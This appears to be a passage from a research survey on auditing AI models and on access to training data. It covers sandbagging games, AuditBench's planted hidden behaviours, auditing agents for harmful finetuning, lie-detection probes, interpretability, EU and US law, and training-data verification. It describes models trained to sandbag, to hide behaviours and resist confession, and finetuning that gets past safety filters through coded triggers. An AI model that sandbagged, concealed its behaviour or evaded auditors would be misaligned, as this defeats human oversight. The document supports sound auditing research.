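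*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, which a model might do to seem less dangerous than it is. One group of researchers, the red team, trained some models to sandbag, and another, the blue team, tried to identify them. The blue team could not do so by reading transcripts or trying different prompts. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate weaker performance, and had given the harmless models odd habits that made them look suspicious.

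The blue team did better when it could train the models. Questioning had failed to reveal that one model was sandbagging, but the model improved sharply after training on a single correct demonstration, which showed that it had been holding back. Other kinds of training didn't help, including training on tests where the models weren't sandbagging. Even with these methods, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, which is no better than chance.

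### AuditBench

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so games with human players stay small. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. All the main results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes programs that only appear to solve impossible problems.

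The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. Most models then readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder form of this training used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger form also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

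The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and write that model's system prompt, and in most configurations it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times in each configuration.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
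| None | 35.5 per cent |
| Have the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0 per cent |
| Have the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2 per cent |
| Dictate the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6 per cent |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0 per cent |
| Read transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9 per cent |
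| Alter internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3 per cent |

Well-organised questioning therefore worked better than the internal tools. Those tools did help with one group, the document-trained models that had received the milder training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 46.9 per cent with five white-box tools, compared with 40.2 per cent with ordinary chat. On models that had received the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them.

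The tool intended to make models more honest was the most harmful. With it, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

Some internal tools helped the agent find behaviour that it usually missed with ordinary chat. One such behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user raised specific legislation. In one of the models with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often label. The tool had picked out features related to AI governance, so the agent knew what to ask about. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools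 that had a helper.

None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. Having the model write the user's messages succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, because the imagined users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

The term "black-box" needs qualifying here, because when the model wrote users' messages, it was partly reproducing its training data. The best tool, which had the model continue raw text, succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on document-trained models, whose training data described the behaviour in words. The gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations, and with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor would also usually have to ask the developer for these functions, because ordinary chat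 products don't offer them.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent. When the agent could have the model continue raw text but had no helper, in two-thirds of its runs it never used the function. In another case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. AuditBench therefore measures what one fairly small model could do with each tool, and a more skilled auditor might get much more from the same access.

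### Auditors who could read the finetuning data

Unlike AuditBench, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) gave its agent the training data. Several AI companies let customers finetune models on the customers' own examples, which the company would naturally have. Some customers may use this service to remove safeguards. The agent could examine the customer's dataset and question the model before and after finetuning. It then gave the finetuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

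They tested it on eight harmful finetuning jobs and five harmless ones, and ran 20 audits of each job with each set of tools. Each harmful dataset got past ordinary content filters because no single example looked dangerous. Several of the resulting models also behaved well on a standard set of harmful requests, and misbehaved only when a request contained a particular phrase or was written in a code.

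The results use a measure called AUROC, the chance that the auditor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| What the agent could do | AUROC | Harmful jobs caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0.563 | 1.4 per cent |
| Run the standard test | 0.761 | 19.4 per cent |
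| Read training examples | 0.849 | 23.1 per cent |
| Read examples and question both models | 0.788 | 20.3 per cent |
| Read examples, question both models and adapt the standard test to what it read | 0.865 | 47.7 per cent |
| All of these, plus get a summary of the whole dataset and run code | 0.811 | 56.2 per cent |

Questioning alone was barely better than guessing, and reading the data was the most useful single form of access. It mainly helped the agent decide what to test. In one case the agent worked out a code from the training examples and used it to put a harmful request to both the original model and the finetuned one. The original model could not interpret the request, but the finetuned one answered it. Questioning in plain English would not have revealed this. Summaries of the whole dataset helped when only 1 per cent of the examples in a dataset were harmful, because an agent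 that read a few examples would probably have missed the harmful ones.

The agent did worst on a dataset of number sequences written by a misaligned model, the kind of data that produces subliminal learning. When the agent caught this job, it was often because it had mistaken the instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to get round the safeguards.

The detection rates in the last column can shift easily because they rest on only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. At that threshold, the agent's detection rate was 4.2 per cent when it had every tool except the ability to run code, compared with 56.2 per cent when it had them all. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the two detection rates were almost the same, at 59.5 and 60.1 per cent. A few unusually high scores for harmless models could explain this pattern, so the AUROC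 figures, which use all the scores, are a better guide.

Some of the false alarms were also arguably correct. For instance, the model finetuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very coherent. Egler and colleagues had labelled the model harmless because this behaviour was unintended.

Finetuning is a favourable case for auditors who inspect training data. A customer's dataset is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, and the auditor also has the model from before the finetuning, so any new behaviour must come from the dataset. An auditor of a frontier model's whole training run has no earlier model to compare it with.

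### Trading access for queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues asked how much internal access an auditor could replace with more queries or more computing power. They varied all three and measured how well an automated auditor did with every combination. The auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. They measured computing power by the number of weights in the probe.

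If two combinations of resources give equally accurate audits, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. A company that refuses to reveal a model's internal activity might then offer more queries instead. But if accuracy stays the same however many queries the auditor adds, more queries cannot replace that access.

#### Fairness gaps

The task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs, and rewarded or penalised this difference during training so that it varied widely. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. At the lowest level of access, it received only the classifier's predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction, then the activity of the three hidden layers (the intermediate steps of the calculation), one layer at a time.

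More access reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access helped little because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs contain everything the auditor needs, and the main source of error is having too few of them. This result supports Cen and colleagues on the kind of claim they mainly had in mind. It is also consistent with the audit of clinical models, where GPT-6 Astra imitated two small networks almost equally well with and without their weights.

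#### Manipulated answers

The next task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor might submit a loan application that a lender's model would refuse. The lender could instead run a similar application that the model would approve with about the same confidence, and report "approve". Goyal and colleagues built such substitutions for another 1,500 small classifiers, always choosing a substitute input that reversed the prediction.

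With predictions alone, its AUROC was about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. "Approve" is an ordinary answer, so to detect that it was wrong for that application, the probe would have needed prior information about how that model makes decisions.

Seeing the raw score added an average of 0.08 to the AUROC, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it still carries details of the application that later layers have discarded, so a mismatch with the submitted application shows up there. With all of this access, the AUROC was about 0.69, averaged over the different numbers of queries and probe sizes, so the audit still made many mistakes even with full access to the hidden layers.

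This is the clearest result in favour of Casper and colleagues, but it covers a narrow case. The probe evaluated each response separately. An auditor with a labelled dataset or an ordinary customer's account can catch some dishonest providers without seeing inside the model. The experiment also depended on the developer handing over the real internal activity from the substituted input. Goyal and colleagues think forging many layers consistently would be harder than changing one answer, but they didn't test a developer that tried. An auditor who had the weights could also run the application and compare the results.

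#### Lies by language models

In the last task, the probe classified a language model's replies as lies or not. Goyal and colleagues used four open models with between 24 and 72 billion weights, and conversations from Liars' Bench, a collection of replies labelled as honest or not. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a system prompt, hidden from the probe, told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and answered correctly about the same statement when not told to deceive.

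| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These are AUROC scores averaged over models. An auditor with 100 labelled conversations and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 30 times as many conversations and no access to hidden layers. Additional queries made up for much, but not all, of the missing access. Nearly all the benefit of hidden-layer access came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score.

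The averages hide large differences between models. With only the text of the reply, the score was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral, a French model. Mistral was also the exception to the general pattern, because access to deeper layers kept improving its score and more conversations could make up for missing layers. A legal standard based on the access needed to audit Gemma might be inadequate for Mistral.

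The probes were then tested on three kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. In one, a model denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful intention. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it would normally give. In the last, it claimed the opposite of what it had established about itself. With all the layers and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. For Llama and Mistral models that changed their answers under pressure, the probes did no better than guessing.

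When the probe had access to hidden layers, training it on more conversations usually lowered its score slightly on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model had been told to lie, rather than lying in general. If so, an auditor who tested a lie detector only on the kind of lie used to build it would think it nearly perfect, and would overestimate how well it detects the lies that matter most, which are those the model tells without being told to.

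#### What the experiment left out

"Data" in this study means queries or conversations. Goyal and colleagues didn't vary access to training data, source code or company records, and they leave training data and weights to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether an auditor should see a developer's files. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the charts comparing combinations of resources show the best of 64 runs, selected by performance on the test data, which a real auditor couldn't do. The scores also apply only to the probes the researchers tried, and a better method might need less access.

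Their recommendation doesn't depend on the exact figures. An audit rule should state the audit's purpose and specify the access, number of queries and computing power together, because a right to see hidden layers is of little use to an auditor who has only ten queries to measure a fairness gap.

### How far interpretability tools can be relied on

The case for white-box access depends on tools that can interpret a model's internal workings. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that its tools weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company nevertheless runs monitors based on some of these tools on its deployed models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved from seeking a full understanding of a model's mechanisms towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, in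 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move from trying to fully reverse-engineer models towards working on practical problems.

The admission is more credible because Anthropic has a strong interest in believing its own tools, but it doesn't mean that auditors can do without them. Lindsey also warns that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may become less informative, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

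*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first copy receives a list of numbers recording the model's internal activity at some point and writes a description of it. The second receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

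This training does not reward a description for being true or readable. A description could contain a false detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction, and readers are more tempted to believe a fluent sentence than a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

They also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded even without the model's training data. The game with four teams had not shown whether internal access could be enough without that data. In the experiment by Egler and colleagues, reading the data helped far more than questioning the models, even without access to internal activity. An auditor who is refused one kind of access may therefore still make progress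 with the other, though no study has yet given auditors each kind separately on the same large set of models.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know what an audit should find and can count how many audits succeed. Nobody knows this for a frontier model trained in the ordinary way.

A planted flaw can be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow finetuning changes a small part of a model's internal activity in ways that simple tools can read, while a flaw that developed gradually over a long training run might be spread more widely. Half their models were also trained on thousands of documents describing the flaw. Their agent was told there was something to find and had ten guesses, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often it would have reported a flaw in a model that had none.

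A planted flaw can also be harder to find than an accidental one. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models directly to sandbag and to fool the tests, which ordinary training doesn't do. AuditBench trained its models not to confess. A model that developed a flaw by accident might reveal it when asked.

Because the differences point both ways, auditors can't transfer the success rates to a natural model. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has some hidden flaw, and uses a method that never raises false alarms. If the method finds 58 per cent of such flaws, like the best tool in AuditBench, and turns up nothing, the remaining chance of a flaw is

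0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5 per cent

If it finds only 22 per cent, the average across tools for the hardest AuditBench models, the chance is still 8 per cent. The auditor can't tell which figure applies without knowing which of the models with planted behaviours the real one resembles.

Even the ranking of tools is uncertain, since it changed with how the researchers planted the behaviour. A method's failures are a better guide to how it will perform on other models than its successes are. If a method misses a flaw that researchers know is there, finding no flaw in another model is weak evidence that the model is sound. The probes scored 0.99 on one kind of lie and 0.67 on others, so a method tested on only one kind of flaw may do much worse on others.

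A test closer to a real audit would use copies of the model being audited, with flaws planted in some of them. The developer or a third party would prepare the copies, and the auditors would examine them all without knowing which had been altered. If the auditors missed most of the planted flaws, that would show that their methods don't work well on this model. If they found every planted flaw and flagged none of the unaltered copies, finding nothing in the original would be stronger evidence that it has no flaws, at least of the kinds planted. The developer would have to do the extra training and grant the same access to every copy.

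Evidence from naturally trained models is still scarce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, using their descriptions of the model's internal activity. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody had planted that belief, and an auditor who read only the transcripts would have missed it. Independent methods supported the finding, so it is good evidence that internal access can reveal real properties of a frontier model. It is unknown how much the audit missed, because there was no list of the model's actual problems to check the results against.

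## Barriers to obtaining and verifying data and code

In the experiments with planted flaws, researchers decided what each auditor could see. Outside such experiments, the developer usually decides, unless a court or regulator overrules it. When an auditor asks to search training data, the developer may say that the search is too difficult or that the files are confidential. These obstacles need different remedies. Nobody can reliably predict a frontier model's behaviour by reading its data, however much access the developer gives. But the lists of data sources, the graders and the training logs already exist as files, and a company could show them to an auditor now.

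An outsider can't always tell whether a company is unable or unwilling to search its training data. In September 2024 OpenAI told a New York court that it did "not currently have tools to search" its training datasets efficiently. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI, alleged that the company had searched for their articles before. OpenAI denies obstructing the publishers. It says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

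### Developers' reasons for secrecy

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". A rival that saw the data mixture or the grader design could copy what worked without repeating the failed experiments.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that secrets can leak by accident, because evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. They recommend precautions used in other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire, logs of every file an auditor opens, and non-disclosure agreements. OpenMined, in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, is more sceptical of such agreements, because a company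 has little control over what people do with information once they have it. An agreement gives an auditing firm a strong reason to be careful, but it can't make a leaked method secret again.

Developers also worry about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers collected from theirs. Goyal and colleagues note that people can do this with ordinary black-box access, and can also extract some training text or work out features of the model's design. That is a reason to limit everyone's queries, but a weak reason to refuse an auditor in particular, since any paying customer can try the same thing without signing a confidentiality agreement.

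Theft of the weights would be more serious. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes when stored at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. A thief with a frontier model's weights could run it without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. But auditors can examine weights through software on the developer's servers without taking a copy, and they don't need the weights to read the training data or the code.

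Protecting privacy can damage the evidence an auditor needs. Web text contains personal details, and some developers also train on users' conversations. News publishers suing OpenAI demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations to see whether the product repeated their articles. OpenAI called this an invasion of its users' privacy, a concern the News Plaintiffs (2025) called "simply a pretext". The court ordered OpenAI to hand over the conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI's software then made more than 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per conversation, and according to the publishers, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called the result "unusable". An auditor who receives redacted files needs a way to check a sample of the redactions against the originals.

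Companies seldom mention legal exposure as a reason for secrecy, but a developer that opens its files may give evidence to people who want to sue it. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, although the judge had found that training on books was fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* states that its models are "trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use". If courts agree, disclosure would carry less legal risk. Better security can't remove this risk, because an auditor checking a developer's claim that it used no pirated books would have to report any they found.

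Access also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone has to set up accounts, supervise visits and answer questions, and that long evaluations can delay a release. They report that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with evaluators and follow a common standard instead of negotiating terms each time.

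### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators access to data and code. California's training-data law, AB 2013, only requires developers to publish a description.

| Rule | Who gets access | What they can see | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Datasets, documents and sometimes source code of high-risk systems | Power from August 2026, but most requirements for these systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
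| AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | General-purpose models, including source code | Enforcement from August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | The public | Summary of training content | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | Description of training datasets | January 2026 |

High-risk systems under the AI Act include those used for hiring, education and credit assessment. Authorities are entitled to full access to the data used to train and test these systems where they need it for their work. Article 74 sets stricter conditions for source code. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

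This order suits most learned systems, whose source code doesn't contain the rules that decide each case, but it can delay an authority that suspects a faulty grader.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment didn't postpone Article 74, but until the requirements apply, an authority has little to check the source code against.

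Suppose a company builds a hiring product on another developer's language model. From December 2027, an authority could ask the company for the job applications it used in training. The company probably wouldn't have the trillions of words used to train the original model. To get that text, the authority would need help from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment also expands the AI Office's enforcement role.

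Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, "including source code". The article doesn't mention training datasets, though the Commission can use other powers to demand documents and information about them. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

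Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make this term more precise. For a minor update, they think black-box access with basic information might be enough. After a large jump in ability, evaluators would get some internal data, such as token probabilities, and substantial information about the model. They would get full white-box access and comprehensive information when abilities change dramatically or the decision to release depends on the evaluation. Some companies have voluntarily given outsiders deeper access since September 2026.

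The public summary that Article 53 requires is much less detailed. The Commission's template asks large developers to list the top 10 per cent of web domains they collected from, by amount of content. A newspaper might learn from the summary that a developer had collected text from its site, but not which articles.

California's law covers generative AI systems offered to Californians and released or substantially modified since 2022. Developers must disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of items (a range is enough), whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. The law doesn't assign any agency to check these disclosures against the data, and China's sampling standard also lets developers check their own data. xAI still sued California in December 2025, arguing that its law forced the company to reveal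 trade secrets.

Trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, prevents a member from requiring access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of letting a company from another member country sell its software. A member therefore couldn't make every developer from the other two countries deposit its training code before launch. A regulator or court can still demand code for a specific investigation if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. The article doesn't mention training data or weights.

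The United States used to promote such clauses internationally. It withdrew its support for them in World Trade Organization talks in October 2023, to leave room for debate at home about regulating technology companies.

### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

Lawsuits have given outsiders more access to OpenAI's training data than any of these laws. In 2024 lawyers for a group of authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, agreed terms with OpenAI for the first outside inspection of the data. According to Futurism, the inspectors would use a computer without internet access in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office. They would have to show identification, sign a non-disclosure agreement and leave their own devices outside. They could take notes but not copy the data.

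In January 2025 the court in that case went further and ordered OpenAI to hand over one complete dataset. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that OpenAI had objected to the burden and to storing the data on a less secure system. The court let it keep the dataset's size and technical details secret and ordered both sides to agree on a new security protocol.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and two months later asked for documents showing which of its articles were in the training data. OpenAI offered what it called a "sandbox", which Wang described as "a very, very tightly controlled environment". It was a single room in San Francisco, and OpenAI supplied the laptops. The publishers' lawyers and experts flew across the country to use it.

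Inside the sandbox, the publishers searched the data on two virtual machines, which are computers simulated by software. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had stopped searches that were still running. By late November 2024 they had spent more than 150 hours searching, according to Austin (2024).

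On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers said they had no reason to think this was intentional. OpenAI says The Times had asked for a change to the machine's settings, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive The Times shouldn't have been using for storage. OpenAI also says no data was lost and the publishers only had to run their searches again. The publishers then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on its own systems.

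Despite these obstacles, the publishers obtained detailed evidence. PPC Land describes the matching rule that The Times and the Daily News group used for the articles they want the court to rule on without a trial. At least 80 per cent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy that OpenAI or Microsoft held, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. A 500-word article has 498 three-word sequences, so about 400 would have to match. Two reports of the same football game might share many short phrases but are unlikely to meet both conditions unless one copies the other.

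OpenAI acknowledges in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that its training data contained news articles, some from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. According to the same filing, the publishers' experts contend that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in the case, or 58 per cent. OpenAI says there is no evidence that it copied the rest.

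Testing the models' outputs would have missed most of this. Experts for The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis sent the models more than 250 million prompts designed to make them reproduce articles. OpenAI reports that the models reproduced parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of those publishers' articles.

In September 2026 both sides asked the court to settle the main questions without a trial. The publishers' motion to penalise OpenAI for its conduct during the search for evidence was still pending.

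### Proving that the files produced the model

The publishers were searching for their own articles, and finding them in OpenAI's files was useful evidence even if other files were missing. Confirming that a developer used no pirated books is harder, because the developer could leave the folder containing them out of the inspection and the auditor would find none in the remaining files.

A developer can bind itself to the contents of a dataset with a cryptographic commitment, a method Kroll and colleagues recommended for decision rules. A hash function turns each document into a 32-byte code. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code. The developer combines the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, repeats this until a single code remains, and publishes that code before training.

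To prove later that a document was in the committed dataset, the developer reveals the document and one code from each level of pairing. For the 3.16 billion documents in OLMo 2's training data, that is 32 codes, or about a kilobyte. Making the commitment also takes little computation. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens take up 132 terabytes at four bytes per token. One processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would need about 37 hours to process them.

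The commitment proves that nobody has changed the dataset since the developer committed to it, but the developer might have trained the model on different data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud look for ways to connect the data to the model's weights. The developer gives the auditor a record of the training run that contains the data in the order it was used, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The auditor picks a stretch of training, loads the checkpoint from the start of that stretch, runs the code on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

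The starting weights also need checking, because a developer could otherwise begin with weights already trained on secret data and claim they were random. Choi and colleagues therefore have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

Repeating a whole training run would be expensive. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the larger Apertus 1.0 model needed about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If a chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, repeating that run would cost about $8.8 million. Repeating five of 100 equal segments of the run would cost about $440,000.

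If the developer had used undisclosed data in 20 of the 100 segments, five random checks would have a 68 per cent chance of including at least one of those segments. If it had used it in only one segment, the chance would be 5 per cent. The 250 planted documents that changed models' behaviour in the poisoning experiment could all fit in one segment.

Choi and colleagues also describe a test that needs less computation. A model usually predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a developer claims to have used certain documents in the tenth segment of training, the checkpoint from the end of that segment should predict them unusually well. The test can expose a developer that lists data it didn't use, but it can't find secret additions because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test.

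Even if a developer is honest, rerunning the training may not reproduce the model exactly, because computers round numbers and different chips may add them in a different order. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Small differences like this build up during training. An auditor has to allow for some mismatch, and a dishonest developer might use that allowance to hide changes.

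*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that removed the mismatch between results from three types of graphics chip. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results and records which way it rounded the close cases, so the auditor can round them the same way. The largest model tested, GPT-2, had 117 million weights. The larger Apertus model has about 600 times as many. To check reinforcement learning, an auditor would also need the saved attempts and scores.

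### Checking without seeing the files

To rerun a segment, the auditor or someone else the developer trusts has to handle its data, code and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The developer turns the training run into a huge set of equations describing every step, then encodes the values in polynomials, which are formulas such as x² + 3x + 2. If any equation is false, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points, so checking one point chosen at random from an enormous range will almost certainly expose the error.

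An auditor can verify a zero-knowledge proof of training quickly, but producing one takes a long time. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step, on 16 images, for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Verifying the proof took 130 milliseconds. An ordinary graphics chip can do the training step itself in a few milliseconds, so producing the proof took on the order of 100,000 times as long.

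At that rate, nobody could produce a proof for a frontier training run. Proving that one answer came from particular weights is more practical. *zkLLM* (2024) reported doing this for models with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, which might be fast enough for spot checks of a product but not for every customer's question.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip. OpenMined explains that the manufacturer builds in a secret key, so outsiders can encrypt files that only that chip can open. The chip also reports a hash of the software it is running. A developer could train a model inside enclaves and obtain a signed record linking the hashes of the data, the code and the final weights. An auditor could send in a search program, which the developer could read first to check that it releases only the agreed answer, such as the number of matches with a list of pirated books.

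Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured how much such protection slows language models running on Nvidia's H100 chips. For most typical queries, the slowdown was less than 7 per cent. Training on thousands of chips is harder to protect, because the chips constantly exchange data. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably had to become more efficient before people could rely on them at large scale.

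Auditors who rely on enclaves must also trust the hardware. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, using a device they built for under $1,000 to read data travelling between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and used them to forge the reports that are supposed to show which software is running. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it trains models in its own data centre. An auditor would therefore want someone else to host the machines or inspect them for tampering.

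OpenMined also proposes a way for auditors to query private files remotely. The auditor receives fake data in the same format as the real data, writes an audit program and sends it to the developer. If the developer approves, the program runs on the real files and the auditor gets only the answer. This gives auditors more freedom than a fixed set of queries, and they don't have to travel to the developer's offices. But the developer can refuse awkward questions, and the auditor still needs a commitment or some other proof that the developer loaded the right files.

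None of these methods shows where the data came from. A developer could commit to a folder of pirated books labelled "licensed", train on it as recorded and produce a valid proof. The auditor would still have to check the licences and contact some of the publishers.

### Models that anyone can check

Ai2's OLMo models avoid many of these problems because anyone can download their data, code and checkpoints. For the original OLMo, Ai2 also published a tool that shows the exact tokens in each training batch. An outsider can load a checkpoint, train it on the listed batches and compare the result with the next published checkpoint. If Ai2 had left a large collection out of the published data, several groups could discover this independently.

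Meta published only the weights of its Llama models, so outsiders can't see which books the models were trained on or what their graders rewarded.

Publishing training data also carries legal risks, and auditors may later lose access to the data. The Pile, the text collection that Duan and colleagues used to test whether texts were in a model's training data, originally included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Its host removed Books3 in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Researchers who hadn't kept a copy could no longer fully check the models trained on it.

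Publishing everything would also give rivals a frontier developer's methods and give attackers its weights. A company that keeps its files private can still publish a cryptographic commitment to them, which is a code computed from the files, before training begins. The code reveals nothing useful about the data and takes very little computation to produce. If a court or regulator demands the training data years later, it can use the code to check whether the company has handed over the files it committed to.

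## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Before 2026, outsiders who assessed a frontier model mostly tested it on terms its developer had set. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside laboratories could run their own tests on early checkpoints before a release. Some received versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read a model's written reasoning, which can reveal that it is deliberately doing badly. Experts in subjects such as biology tried the models on realistic tasks and reported how much the models helped.

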